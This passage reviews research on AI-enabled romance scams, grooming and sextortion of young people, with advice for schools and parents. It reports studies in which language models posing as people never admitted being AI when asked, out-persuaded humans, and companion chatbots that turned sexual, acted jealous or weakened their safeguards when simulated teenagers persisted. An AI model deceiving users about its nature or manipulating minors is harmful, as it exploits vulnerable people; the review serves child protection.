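The most direct evidence comes from *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), a study of romance scams. The participants, all adults, thought they had joined a study of how people form relationships online. For seven days they texted with two partners, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. They believed both partners were people, but one was a language model. Both partners tried to build trust, and on the last day each asked the participant to install a harmless app.

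Participants trusted the AI more than the human (p = 0.007), mainly because they felt a stronger emotional connection with it. They sent it 70% to 80% of all their messages. When the requests came, 46% did what the AI asked and 18% did what the human asked.

The study's result for trust is firmer than its result for compliance. Only 22 people completed the study, so the compliance percentages amount to about ten people agreeing to the AI's request and four to the human's. Each person received both requests, and the difference is statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if everyone who agreed to the human's request also agreed to the AI's. The human also recommended a puzzle game while the AI recommended a productivity tool, which may explain some of the difference.

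Participants in the study had to keep talking every day, whereas many targets of real scams stop replying to a stranger. They were asked to install a free app, which is a much smaller request than sending money or a sexual picture. The human partners had only six hours of training, so experienced scammers might have compared better with the AI. Researchers could not ethically repeat the study with children, so nobody knows whether a 14-year-old would be easier or harder to win over.

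Some participants suspected during the week that their partner was an AI, but nearly all of them decided that it was human after all, sometimes because of a simple excuse. When the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly picked which one, so people could see the signs once they knew to look. Asking directly doesn't help. Gressel and colleagues put questions such as "Are you a bot?" to three commercial models that were posing as people, and the models never disclosed that they were AI.

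Gressel and colleagues interviewed 34 people with inside knowledge of scam operations in late 2024 and 2025. All of them said the operations used AI in their daily work, mostly to translate, polish and draft messages. None described a scam that AI ran from start to finish. Scammers had not automated that far mainly because forced labour was still cheaper.

Larger studies of persuasion have found similar results. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. On a 100-point scale, AI shifted opinions on British policy by 4.6 points more than debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of major international competitions. In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7p compared with a chat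 on a neutral topic, and AI raised it by about 21p.

AI lost its advantage over the debaters when the researchers limited it to human message length and typing speed, so the advantage probably came from how many claims it could fit into a conversation. That can't explain the romance-scam result, because the AI in that study kept its messages short. One participant called it "a very good listener". A lonely teenager is probably more vulnerable to an attentive listener than to a large number of arguments.

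Hackenburg and colleagues found that the effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when they contacted people again five to ten months later. That decline offers little protection when an offender needs only one payment or one picture. It is less clear how much more persuasive AI becomes when it tailors messages to the person. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites one study in which messages fitted to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive, and another that found only small effects.

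### Whether people can spot AI

Most people cannot reliably tell AI text, voices or faces from real ones, even when told to look for AI. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), people chatted by text for five minutes with a person and an AI, then said which was the person. They picked GPT-4.5 as the person 73% of the time, and newer models have since overtaken it. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites experiments in which people judged whether AI had written someone's self-description and were right 50% to 52% of the time, about chance. In another study it cites, training raised accuracy to only about 55%. People who write with AI every day do much better, so some teenagers may be better at this than their teachers.

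Voices are nearly as hard to judge. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (2026), Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues tested 172 people aged 18 to 30, who were right about 54% of voices and 65% of faces. They tended to be no less confident when they were wrong about a voice. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) cites a study in which listeners thought a cloned voice belonged to the real speaker about 80% of the time. A pupil who gets a call that sounds like her brother therefore has little reason to trust her own judgement of whether it is him.

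Even 65% accuracy at telling AI faces from real ones is not much use in practice. Ivory and colleagues' participants recognised 57% of the AI faces but also called 26% of the real ones artificial. If ten in every hundred new contacts used an AI-made face, a teenager with the same skill would catch about six of them, miss four, and wrongly suspect 24 people with real photos.

There are fewer studies of children. Langer, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Children's susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence*, showed 37 children aged 6 to 10 texts, faces, art and pictures of objects. The children were right 49% of the time, compared with 59% for a group of adults. Children who used more technology at home did worse, so growing up with devices does not seem to teach this skill.

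Pupils at an American summer camp did better in *Detecting AI Impostors* (Schumacher, Rajarajan and colleagues, 2026), a study in which middle-schoolers played a chat game with AI players that imitated them and their classmates. Pupils' votes correctly identified an AI 79% of the time on the first day and 87% on the second, although chance could explain the improvement (p = 0.10). These scores overstate their skill, because random votes would be right 60% of the time in the first round of a game with three pupils and three AIs, and each pupil could easily recognise the AI posing as them. The pupils also came to rely less on how messages sounded and more on things the AI could not know, such as the colour of the wall. That approach also applies to messages that appear to come from a friend.

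Training people to spot flaws in AI pictures has had mixed results. *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) found that ordinary adults caught 51% of AI faces after a five-minute lesson, compared with 31% for untrained adults. The trained adults still could not tell AI faces from real ones better than chance. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) found that analysts gained nine percentage points from a 30-minute course, mostly because they mistook fewer real pictures for fakes.

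Lessons about one particular image generator give the best results. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, randomly assigned 524 adults to learn either the flaws of one generator or flaws common to several. Accuracy on single faces made with GPT-5 rose from 82% to 94% after the specific lesson and stayed at about 75% after the general one. The general lesson made people worse at judging faces from another generator. Among the 342 people who returned five months later, accuracy had not fallen significantly. But a pupil looking at a profile picture doesn't know which generator made it, if any did, and companies keep releasing new ones.

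Like the people who took the scam quizzes, all of these people knew to look for fakes, so a teenager chatting with a new friend will probably be worse at spotting them.

### The rules one by one

| Rule | What it relied on | What AI changes | Does it survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look for bad spelling | Offenders often wrote carelessly or in a foreign language | A language model writes fluently and can copy a teenager's style | No |
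| Check the photo | Offenders reused pictures that an image search could find | A newly made face has no earlier copies online | Partly: a match is a warning, but no match proves nothing |
| Ask for a video call | The offender didn't look like his profile picture | He can wear someone else's face live | Partly: refusing a call is a warning, but agreeing to one proves little |
| Avoid strangers | Offenders were people the child did not know | A stranger can pose as a friend, or become one over weeks at little cost | Weakly: it never covered offenders the child knew |
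| Don't send sexual images | The offender needed the child to supply a picture | Anyone can make a fake from an ordinary photograph | Partly: it removes one source of pictures |
| Distrust requests for secrecy, money or a change of app | The offender has to ask for what he wants | AI can make the request more persuasive, but the offender still has to make it | Yes, with exceptions |
| Check through a second channel | The offender controls only one account or number | A cloned voice makes an incoming call convincing | Yes, if the young person starts the second contact |
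| Tell someone | An outsider is not under the offender's influence | A chatbot may take the outsider's place | Yes, if the young person tells a human being |

Schools should stop teaching pupils to spot scams by bad spelling. The rule now does harm, because pupils who learn it may take error-free writing as a sign of honesty.

Checking a photo with an image search still has some use. *When Suspicion Becomes Detection* (Amirkhani, Krüger and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of Australian scam reports in which victims commonly discovered the truth by searching the internet or asking family and friends. An image search works against a scammer who has copied someone's pictures, but it finds no match for a new AI-generated face, and a pupil may wrongly conclude that the photo has passed the check.

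Video calls have also become a less reliable way to check someone's identity. Gressel and colleagues report that scam operations routinely use short "verification" calls with a swapped face. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026) explains that a live face swap needs only one public photo and an ordinary graphics card, and mentions a fraud in which someone transferred $25 million after a video call with a fake finance chief. The study also tested asking callers to make unexpected gestures, which can expose flaws in the false face. Some gestures helped little or not at all, and the test involved only six people, so it is no basis for a classroom rule. Young people should still treat endless excuses for not calling as a warning, but they need to know that a successful call doesn't prove identity and that an adult who is who he claims to be can still be a groomer.

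The rule against sending sexual images can't prevent fakes, so teachers should present it as one precaution among several. Otherwise, a girl who followed it and still finds a fake of herself may think she did something wrong.

Checking through a second channel works well when someone impersonates a person the pupil already knows. If someone claiming to be her brother messages or calls to ask for money, she rings the number she already had for him or asks about something only the two of them would know. The rule does not help with a friend she has met only online, because he gave her every account and number she has for him. In that case she has to ask another person what they think.

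AI weakens the "tell someone" rule least. A pupil can follow it without working out whether her online friend is real, and a friend or parent who hasn't spent weeks in the conversation can judge it more calmly. The main new risk is that she tells a chatbot instead, as some minors in Thorn's survey had done. Teachers should explain that "tell someone" means telling a person.

### Judging the request instead of the sender

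AI has most weakened the rules about who the sender appears to be. Most of the rules that still work are about what he asks for. An offender can now easily fake a name, face, voice or writing style. But he gets nothing from a young person who never sends money or images, never meets him and never hides the relationship, unless he can fake a picture of that person.

Scam operations offer some evidence that rules about requests still work against AI. The people Gressel and colleagues interviewed used AI every day, and it improved their conversations with targets, but the operations still moved promising targets to private apps and eventually asked for money. Rules about requests also cover offenders the victim knows, such as a former boyfriend who demands pictures, when checking his identity would not help.

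Judging the request has limits, though, because a scam can start with one that seems harmless. In the romance-scam study, the final request was to install an ordinary app. In a real scam, that app might be a fake investment platform, and the loss would come later. A lesson that lists only alarming requests will miss these small first ones, so pupils need to ask where a request could lead.

Teenagers often switch apps and keep secrets with honest friends, so they will soon stop respecting a rule that treats every change of app as a danger. A combination of requests is a stronger warning sign. A new online friend who wants to switch apps may have a good reason, but one who also wants the friendship kept secret deserves more suspicion. A request for money, sexual pictures or secrecy from every adult should be a sufficient warning on its own.

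People may also go along with a request they recognise as bad. Amirkhani and colleagues cite research in which some romance-scam victims carried on despite their suspicions, hoping the relationship might be genuine. The 24 Iranian victims they interviewed recognised the deception gradually, under emotional and social pressure. This is another reason to attach an action to each rule, such as showing the conversation to a friend before replying.

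No trial seems to have compared lessons about requests with lessons about fake identities. The case for teaching about requests is that lessons about fake identities are weak and scammers still have to ask for something. That is enough reason for a school to shift its emphasis to requests, but it doesn't show that the change would prevent more abuse.

### When the manipulator is the product

Companion chatbots are a harder case because there may be no offender with a hidden goal. Their makers design them to form emotional attachments, as *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025) notes, and a user may want that. The problem begins when the chatbot turns a conversation with a minor sexual, or reacts like a jealous partner when she leaves.

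Researchers know more about the risks young people face from chatbots than about how often they occur. *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026) cites an analysis of young people's chatbot conversations that identified 84 risks, including sexual abuse, grooming and emotional dependence. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of romantic role-play on the companion service Character.AI, leaves to future research how often and in what circumstances chatbots become overtly sexual. It also notes that the company cannot review sexual content in advance because the model generates it during the conversation. The study found gaps in how the service handled characters that appeared to be children.

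Tests with simulated teenagers suggest that a chatbot's safe first answer is weak evidence that it will stay safe when a teenager persists. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots in mental health conversations with simulated users aged 13 to 17. When the simulated teenager pushed back on an answer, chatbots without special instructions about teenage users failed 10 to 12 percentage points more often on diagnosis, medication and drugs. The increase appeared in more than 80% of the chatbots. The test did not cover sexual content. If chatbots behave the same way there, a teacher who tries one briefly and gets a refusal learns little about how it would answer a persistent 14-year-old.

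Character.AI, which makes AI companions, had faced lawsuits over the deaths of users under 18 before it announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. The bankruptcy does not settle whether its chatbots contributed to those deaths. In early December a buyer won the platform at auction, subject to court approval. According to the company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, users' data will go to the buyer, except for the accounts and data of under-18s. That exception might not cover a teenager who had lied about her age.

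There seems to be no trial of any lesson about companion chatbots, so a school has to design its own lesson from this evidence. Telling pupils that the partner isn't real will not achieve much, because users can know this and still feel attached. In the study by Langer and colleagues, 95% of the 6- to 10-year-olds already understood that the AI character was not alive.

It is more useful to discuss what attachment to a chatbot leads pupils to do. A chatbot doesn't feel lonely, even when it writes that it will be, so a pupil can close the app mid-sentence without hurting anyone. She can also ask whether the chatbot urges her to stay when she wants to leave, to keep the conversations from her friends, to spend money, or to continue with sexual talk after she has changed the subject. If it does, she should stop, report it and show the conversation to someone she trusts. She should never upload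 sexual pictures to a chatbot, because she can't control what happens to them afterwards.

A teacher who makes fun of pupils with AI girlfriends will silence the ones who most need to talk. It is better to tell pupils that wanting someone who always answers is normal, and then to discuss what they can't learn from a partner that needs nothing back. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) quotes users who said that many teenagers turn to these apps for comfort, creativity and getting through hard times. Some of them supported stronger protection for minors but thought that sudden, total bans did harm.

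Criminals run some chatbots, and pupils usually cannot tell which ones. They don't need to, because a demand for money, pictures or secrecy calls for the same response whether it comes from a company's product, a scammer's software or a person typing.

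## What parents can do

AI weakens the advice to tell someone less than it weakens most other rules, and young people who tell an adult usually tell a parent. Schools and charities also ask parents to talk with their children about life online, set rules, monitor or filter what happens on the phone, and respond well when something goes wrong. Researchers call the first three parental mediation. They have mostly studied it by asking children or parents what happens at home, then checking which families report more bullying, sexting or contact with strangers.

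### Talking, rules and monitoring

Among the things parents can do, talking with their children has the best record. *Parental mediation profiles across six European countries* (Wang, 2026) summarises a meta-analysis of 52 studies with 74,159 participants. It found that rules cut screen time more than conversation did, but that talking with children and going online with them did more to reduce risks such as cyberbullying and exposure to sexual content. A later meta-analysis of 88 studies found that no single approach was best for everything. Both meta-analyses cover online risks in general, so they are only indirect evidence about grooming and sextortion.

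*A Routine Activity Approach to Understand Cybergrooming among Adolescents from Six Countries* (2019) reports a survey on grooming of 5,938 people aged 12 to 18. Those whose parents guided their internet use shared less private information online, and the study recommends teaching parents to give such guidance. Sharing less probably gives a groomer less information to exploit. But each participant answered only once, so the survey can't show whether the guidance came first.

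Studies disagree on whether parents' rules protect young people online. The 2025 review *Parental mediation and the use of social networks* lists one study that linked stricter rules to more contact with strangers, and two that found no link between restrictions and being cyberbullied. *The Effect of Parental Control on Cyber-Victimization in Adolescence* (Álvarez-García, Núñez and colleagues, 2019), a survey of 3,360 Spanish adolescents, found that rules and supervision were associated with less risk-taking online and, through that, with less victimisation. The family relationship may explain some of the disagreement. The Chinese study *Beyond Restriction* found that rules were associated with more cyberbullying victimisation only among boys who felt alienated from their parents.

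Many family internet rules also don't cover contact with strangers. *The Role of Parental Mediation and Age* cites a Spanish study in which 70% of parents had rules about the internet. Most of the rules limited which days children could go online, and fewer dealt with chatting to strangers.

The evidence for filters and monitoring software is no better. *Challenges faced by parents in preventing online child sexual exploitation and abuse* (Punjani, 2026) reports an Israeli study that linked technical controls with more sexting and an American one that found no link. In the American study, teenagers were less likely to send or receive sexual messages when parents combined rules with conversation. Research on sexting has also linked monitoring with less parental awareness of children's sexual experiences online, while parents who talked with their older children tended to know more.

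### Why these correlations mislead

Parents often tighten the rules because something has happened. Suppose strict rules have no effect, and 400 of 1,000 families have them. Over a year, offenders target 100 of the children, 40 of them in strict families. The parents of 30 of the other 60 victims find out and bring in strict rules. A researcher who surveys everyone afterwards will find 70 victims among 430 strict families (16%) and 30 among the 570 others (5%), so strict rules will seem to triple the risk.

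The same problem can make talking look more protective than it is. A girl who trusts her parents may talk to them more and also be less lonely, and so less drawn to a flattering stranger. Girls who talk to their parents would then be at lower risk even if the conversations did nothing to reduce it. *Cybergrooming Victimization Among Young People*, a systematic review, notes that most grooming studies surveyed people only once, so researchers could not separate the causes of victimisation from its consequences.

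Studies that follow the same children for years help show which events came first, but few have looked at sexual harm. *Does Parental Mediation of Technology Use Moderate the Associations between Cyber Aggression*, a three-year American study, found that online victimisation was less closely tied to later substance use among children whose parents talked with them more. This suggests that talking may limit the damage, though family closeness could also explain the result.

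Wang followed pupils in six European countries from 2021 to 2023. About 40% reported that their parents were largely uninvolved in their digital lives, and that share rose by 12 to 25 percentage points over the two years, depending on the country. These pupils did worse on measures of wellbeing than those with moderately involved parents, while high involvement added less to wellbeing. The study shows that many parents withdraw during the years when adults approach teenagers more often, but it did not test whether parental involvement protects against abuse.

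It seems sensible for parents to talk with their children regularly and to explain any rules instead of relying on them. The evidence is more favourable for conversation than for rules, and conversation has little obvious risk.

### What gets in the way

Punjani reviewed 19 studies, all but two of high quality, and grouped the obstacles parents face into six themes: limited knowledge, awkward communication, difficulty choosing a strategy, weak digital skills, cultural taboos and a lack of support. In a Malaysian study, 40% of parents did not know the term "online grooming". Some mothers in Delhi thought abuse without physical contact didn't warrant involving the police and pictured offenders as poor, uneducated strangers.

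Some parents who understood the danger were too embarrassed to discuss it easily. Irish parents struggled to explain pornography in words suited to a child's age, and some avoided the subject. Single parents and those working full time had little energy left for such talks. Several studies found that mothers supervised daughters more closely than sons, which leaves a gap in protection against financial sextortion, since most of those who report it are boys.

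Parents wanted schools and health professionals to help, but the studies found little coordination between school and home. A school could start by sending parents the three or four rules it teaches their children, with a sentence parents can use to bring up each one.

### How parents and teenagers would answer a groomer

Parents and children may also disagree about what a safe response looks like. In *From Vulnerable to Resilient*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed ten simulated chats to 51 American parents of teenagers and 23 teenagers aged 13 to 17. The researchers adapted the chats from real conversations in which groomers wrote to adult volunteers posing as children, and used a language model to update the slang. The chats progressed from a request for a phone number to an invitation to meet. For each chat, participants wrote one reply that would make a teenager more vulnerable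 and one that would keep a teenager safe, then explained the difference.

| Type of reply | Parents | Teenagers |
|---|---|---|
| **Seen as risky** | | |
| Encouraging the conversation | 44% | 58% |
| Agreeing to a request, such as sharing a number | 36% | 35% |
| Revealing that one is alone, lonely or unsure | 23% | 17% |
| Reassuring the stranger, for example by promising secrecy | 16% | 12% |
| **Seen as safe** | | |
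| Setting a boundary | 72% | 67% |
| Refusing or ending the chat | 56% | 57% |
| Showing awareness of the risk, or that others know | 37% | 31% |
| Dodging the question | 16% | 17% |

Parents and teenagers largely agreed, and most of the differences are too small to mean much with only 23 teenagers. The largest is that teenagers more often portrayed friendly or flirtatious engagement as the risk, while parents put slightly more weight on admitting to being alone or lonely. Both groups set boundaries early on and refused outright once the stranger became sexual or asked to meet.

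Some replies that participants considered safe would keep the conversation going. Teenagers accepted a request with conditions, such as staying "just friends", in 11% of their safe replies, and parents in 8%. A patient groomer could accept that condition. Zhang and colleagues did not test which replies would deter an offender, and participants knew from the start that the study was about unwanted sexual solicitation.

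More than half of the teenagers had already received such solicitations. Parents reported fewer for their own children, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that parents may underestimate the problem. However, they deliberately recruited parents and teenagers from different families, so the parents' children may actually have received fewer solicitations.

Families can try the study's method at home. A parent and child could each write a reply to a harmless-looking question from a stranger, such as whether the child will be alone on Saturday, and compare answers. They should then discuss whom the child would tell, which the study could not cover because it looked only at replies to the stranger.

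### Whom victims tell

*Why They Speak Up (or Don't)* (Schittenhelm, Weber and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 908 Germans aged 14 to 17, of whom 400 had experienced at least one grooming situation. Of these victims, 42% had told both friends and adults, 31% only friends, 13% only adults and 14% nobody. Boys told adults as often as girls did. Among the 201 victims who said which adult they had told, 176 named one or both parents. The police, a therapist and a school social worker were each named once.

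These rates are higher than in earlier studies, in which about two-thirds of victims told someone. Teenagers counted as victims after a single incident, and brief incidents may be easier to mention than months of abuse. A market research company recruited the teenagers through a panel that required parents' consent, which may have left out some of the families where telling is hardest.

Embarrassment was the strongest reason for not telling an adult. On a five-point scale, victims who had told no adult rated it 3.7, compared with 2.9 among those who had. Fear of punishment showed a similar gap (3.2 against 2.3), and fear of not being believed a smaller one (3.0 against 2.4). Threats from the offender were the weakest reason, and the two groups did not differ on it. Some teenagers wrote that adults would overreact or ban them from the internet, and one wrote "I'm in love with the person" as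 a reason not to tell an adult.

Parents can influence several of these reasons. A mother who takes away her daughter's phone after a disclosure may think she is protecting her, while the daughter learns not to tell her next time. *Parental Responses to Online Sexual Grooming Events Experienced by Their Teenage Children* notes that groomers press victims to hide the relationship from their parents, and that parents' support matters for recovery.

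The best reason to teach friends as well as parents is that 31 in every 100 victims told only friends. If a lesson led a third of those friends to help the victim tell an adult, the share of victims an adult could help would rise from 55 to about 65 in 100. No trial seems to have tested this, but research on other sexual abuse suggests that victims often tell a friend before they tell an adult.

Victims feared that friends would laugh at them, exclude them or spread the story at school, so pupils should practise saying "I believe you" and keeping the story out of group chats. They should also offer to go with the victim to an adult, and know that they can tell an adult themselves if the victim is in danger. They shouldn't message the offender or feel responsible for solving the problem. Victims were more likely to tell friends when others had described similar experiences, so a lesson could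 include another teenager's account of speaking up.

### Whether programmes for parents work

*Effect of Digital Safety Interventions on Parental Practices* (Zgambo, Anyango and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 11 studies of programmes for parents, six of them randomised trials. Parents generally learned more and felt more ready to act, but seldom changed what they did, apart from reducing screen time. In one study, a single session made parents more likely to say they would talk to their child about cyberbullying, including about saving evidence and telling an adult. The only study that the review lists as measuring cyberbullying victimisation found no significant effect, but it had just 64 participants. None of the studies measured grooming or sexual exploitation.

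Six of the 11 studies took place in Turkey, Iran, Thailand and Malaysia, so the research is not confined to rich countries. Parenting programmes are also a proven way to reduce violence against children in general. Adding online safety to them is a reasonable way to reach poorer families, but the studies Zgambo and colleagues reviewed can't show whether it would reduce online abuse.

*Universal parent-focused child sexual abuse prevention* (Abourjaily, Guastaferro and colleagues, 2025) describes a planned US evaluation of Smarter Parents. Safer Kids., a two-hour workshop for parents of children under 13. Parents role-play answers to children's questions and learn about healthy sexual development, talking about abuse, and safety at home and online. An earlier pilot with 31 parents had promising results but no comparison group. The new study aims to compare 206 parents who attend with 206 who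 don't, without random assignment, and to ask about their knowledge, intentions and protective behaviour for three months. It will not measure whether fewer children are abused. Abourjaily and colleagues also cite a review of 24 such programmes, of which only seven had been tested in randomised trials.

Figures on parents' attendance are scarce. Zgambo and colleagues report samples of 28 to 360 parent-child pairs, but not the share of invited parents who took part. The earlier Pennsylvania campaign trained far fewer parents than pupils, though it offered parent training only to families in the child welfare system. In the new project, organisers can offer meals, childcare, transport or gift cards, and they record how many parents register and how many attend.

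Low attendance limits even a good programme. If 15% of a school's parents attend a workshop, and it gets 20% of them to start talking to their children, only 3% of families will have changed. Workshops of this kind take at most 20 parents, so a school with 600 families would need 30 workshops to reach one parent from each. A short task that pupils take home, such as choosing a trusted adult with a parent, could reach more families, though some parents will ignore it.

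### A plan for a 13-year-old

This plan is untested, but it follows Schittenhelm and colleagues' advice that adults should respond to victims' hopes and avoid doing what victims fear.

Before anything happens, a parent can raise the subject at a relaxed moment, such as a car journey, and keep it to five minutes. They could say, "Some people online try to get pictures or money out of kids, boys as well as girls. Sometimes it's someone the kid knows. If anyone asks you to keep a secret from me, or makes you feel trapped, tell me. You won't lose your phone for telling me, even if you've already sent something." Parents should promise not to take the phone only if they will keep that promise.

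Then the parent asks, "Who would you tell if you couldn't face telling me?" They save that person's number and agree on a word the child can text to mean "I need to talk". The parent adds that the same deal covers fake pictures, and that the child can ask for advice about a friend without naming them. They talk about it again every few months.

**The first five minutes after a disclosure.**

| Minute | What the parent does | What the parent might say |
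|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sits down and keeps a level voice | "I'm glad you told me. I believe you, and you're not in trouble." |
| 2 | Listens without asking "why did you?" | "Tell me as much as you want to. You can stop whenever you like." |
| 3 | Checks for immediate danger | "Is anyone threatening you, or have you agreed to meet? Have you thought about hurting yourself?" |
| 4 | Protects the evidence and the child's trust | "You're keeping your phone. Let's not reply, pay or delete anything yet." |
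| 5 | Agrees the next step | "Let's work out who can help. I'll tell you before I speak to anyone else." |

If the child is in immediate danger, the parent should call the emergency services straight away and stay with the child. Otherwise, advice on reporting and removing pictures can wait until the child has finished talking. The parent shouldn't ask to see a sexual picture or promise to keep everything secret.

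A child who is fond of the offender may defend him. Insulting the offender could end the conversation, so the parent might say, "You can miss him and still want this to stop." A parent who panics and shouts can come back ten minutes later, apologise, and begin again with "I believe you".

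## How to run a programme without doing harm

A parent can prepare one child in a few short conversations, but a school has to teach hundreds of pupils at once. Some of those pupils are already being abused, and a careless lesson can frighten them or make them feel at fault.

Three reviews are the best guide to designing a programme. WHO listed the features that successful programmes share, drawing mostly on research into problems such as bullying, drugs and risky sex. *Effective Components of School-Based Prevention Programs for Child Abuse*, a 2021 meta-analysis by Gubbels, van der Put and colleagues, compared 37 studies to find which features were associated with larger gains in knowledge and self-protection skills. *Unpacking School-Based Child Sexual Abuse Prevention Programs*, by Lu, Barlow and colleagues (2022), is a realist review of 62 studies, a type of review that tries to explain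 how a programme works and for whom. It did not test whether the features it identified make lessons more effective.

| Feature | Outcome | Effect size with it | Effect size without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games or quizzes | Knowledge | 0.97 | 0.49 |
| Teaching that abuse is never the child's fault | Knowledge | 0.78 | 0.41 |
| Involving parents | Skills | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Training school staff | Skills | 0.38 | 1.21 |
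| Identifying a trusted person | Skills | 0.14 | 0.72 |
| Role play, rehearsal and feedback | Skills | 0.58 | 0.40 (difference not significant) |

These figures come from Gubbels and colleagues, who ran about 90 such comparisons. Fifteen were statistically significant, and chance alone would have produced four or five. Programmes also differed in several ways, so an effect attributed to one feature may come from another. For example, programmes that used puppets also tended to teach social skills. The pupils were eight or nine years old on average, and no study measured whether abuse became less common.

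### Age and number of sessions

Schools should teach prevention before pupils need it, since some sextortion victims are 12 or younger. Gubbels and colleagues found much larger gains in skills among preschoolers (1.53) than among primary pupils (0.33), but only three of the studies took place in preschools. An earlier meta-analysis they cite found that age differences had disappeared by the follow-up.

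Lu and colleagues found ten studies that supported adapting lessons to pupils' development. Young children learn concrete rules more easily than abstract ideas, while older ones may already know much of the lesson. A nine-year-old can learn to tell an adult when someone online asks her to keep a secret, but a 14-year-old also needs practice in refusing a boyfriend who keeps asking for a picture. Yet 30% of the online safety programmes that WHO examined used the same content for every age.

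The reviews consistently find that pupils learn more when they meet the same ideas repeatedly. In the meta-analysis, each additional session was associated with a knowledge gain about 0.06 larger, so five more sessions would add roughly 0.3. The number of sessions made no clear difference to skills, but shorter sessions were associated with larger gains. Lu and colleagues suggest that repetition need not take more time, because short sessions hold children's attention and leave more chances to go over the material. Four half-hour lessons are therefore probably better than two one-hour lessons, at least for younger pupils.

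WHO considers a single assembly, film or play unlikely to work, and notes that successful cyberbullying programmes lasted 22 weeks on average. That average doesn't show that shorter programmes fail. The 40-minute grooming prevention lesson in Spain had a promising result, but its pupils wrote their own advice instead of listening to a speaker.

### Practice in class

WHO found strong evidence that programmes teaching concrete skills do considerably better than those that mainly provide information. Lu and colleagues found 18 studies in favour of interactive teaching. In the meta-analysis, programmes that used role play had larger gains, but the difference could be due to chance, partly because 16 of the 22 studies of skills included role play, which left few for comparison.

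Games seem to help pupils learn facts, but only two studies of skills used them, and these showed no extra benefit. WHO warns that games may work less well without other kinds of teaching. A quiz can teach the signs of pressure, but pupils still need to practise what they would say.

Role play should cover more than ending the conversation. Zhang and colleagues point out that a teenager is unlikely to block someone who has only asked about her family. A class could work through one online friendship as it changes. When the friend asks who else is at home, pupils practise a friendly reply that reveals nothing. When he asks them to keep the friendship secret, they refuse and tell an adult. When he wants to meet, they stop replying and show someone the conversation.

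In the role-play, the teacher should read the friend's lines from a card, so that no pupil has to practise manipulating a classmate. Pupils should be free to watch rather than take part, without giving a reason, because the scene may resemble something that has happened to them.

Programmes that had children identify a trusted person produced much smaller gains in skills, a result that Gubbels and colleagues did not expect and that is harder to explain. The other two reviews favour this step. Schools should keep it, since victims need to know whom to tell, but should do more than have pupils write down a name. Pupils can also practise how to begin the conversation and what to do if the first adult doesn't listen.

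### Practice with AI

Unlike a worksheet, a language model can play a scammer who responds to whatever the learner types. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Experiencer, Helper, or Observer*, tested this with 144 adults aged 50 and over in China. All participants read a guide to the warning signs of investment and health scams. They were then randomly assigned to chat with an AI scammer, advise an AI character whom a scammer had contacted, read a scam conversation, or do nothing more.

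Deng and colleagues gave the AI a fixed list of manipulation techniques and let participants stop whenever they liked. The character who needed advice repeated what the scammer had said and asked for help. Participants had to explain what was wrong, because vague advice such as "don't trust it" was not enough.

Participants who had chatted with the scammer or advised the character were better at spotting warning signs in new conversations than those who had only read the guide. Those who gave advice also did better than those who read a scam conversation. But the groups no longer differed at a later follow-up. The practice groups had also spent longer on the subject than the guide-only group. Every test conversation was a scam, so the study can't show whether practice made people suspicious of honest messages.

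The Chinese fraud simulation for undergraduates had a similarly modest result. *Attention* (2026) describes a simulated social network with AI characters, built to study what stops young adults from speaking up against cyberbullying. It reports that similar simulations have helped people practise counselling and conflict resolution.

Nobody seems to have tested an AI groomer on minors. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could one day help teenagers practise responding to grooming, but urge great caution because of reports that chatbots have harmed young people. They want clinical experts in adolescent development to advise on any such tool, and they want safeguards in place before teenagers use it.

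Caution about having pupils practise with an AI groomer is justified. To be convincing, it would have to flatter a child, isolate her and press for more, which a companion chatbot should never do. Tests with simulated teenagers have shown that chatbots' safeguards can weaken when a user persists. A pupil who has been abused might relive it alone at a screen, and others might type in real names and secrets that the company then stores.

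On this evidence, schools should not give pupils a chatbot that plays a groomer. Advising a fictional friend is a safer exercise, and it suits teenagers because many victims tell only their friends. It doesn't need AI, since a teacher can read out the friend's messages one at a time while the class writes replies. For older pupils, a school might try a chatbot that plays a scammer, provided it asks only for money or passwords and uses a fixed list of techniques. Pupils should be able to stop at any time, with an adult in the room and a discussion afterwards.

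### Who teaches, boosters and links to other lessons

*Think Again* (2026), by the Youth Endowment Fund, a British charity that funds research on preventing youth violence, reports that 31% of secondary teachers of relationships education and related subjects had never been trained to teach them. Both WHO and Lu and colleagues favour training, but the meta-analysis found that skills improved more with untrained staff.

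This is less puzzling given that 14 of the 16 results for untrained staff came from two studies of one programme, whose teachers read from a detailed script. Trials of that programme had involved preschoolers, the age group with the largest gains. Gubbels and colleagues also counted staff as untrained whenever a study did not mention training. The result is therefore better evidence for giving teachers a good script than for skipping training. WHO likewise found that programmes with detailed manuals and continuing supervision tend to do better.

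There was no clear difference between programmes led by teachers and those led by outside specialists. A school can therefore use its own staff, who will still be there when a pupil decides to talk a month later. In the train-the-trainer model, experts prepare teachers to run the programme themselves. Lu and colleagues describe one such programme in Ecuador, whose pupils kept their knowledge and skills for six months.

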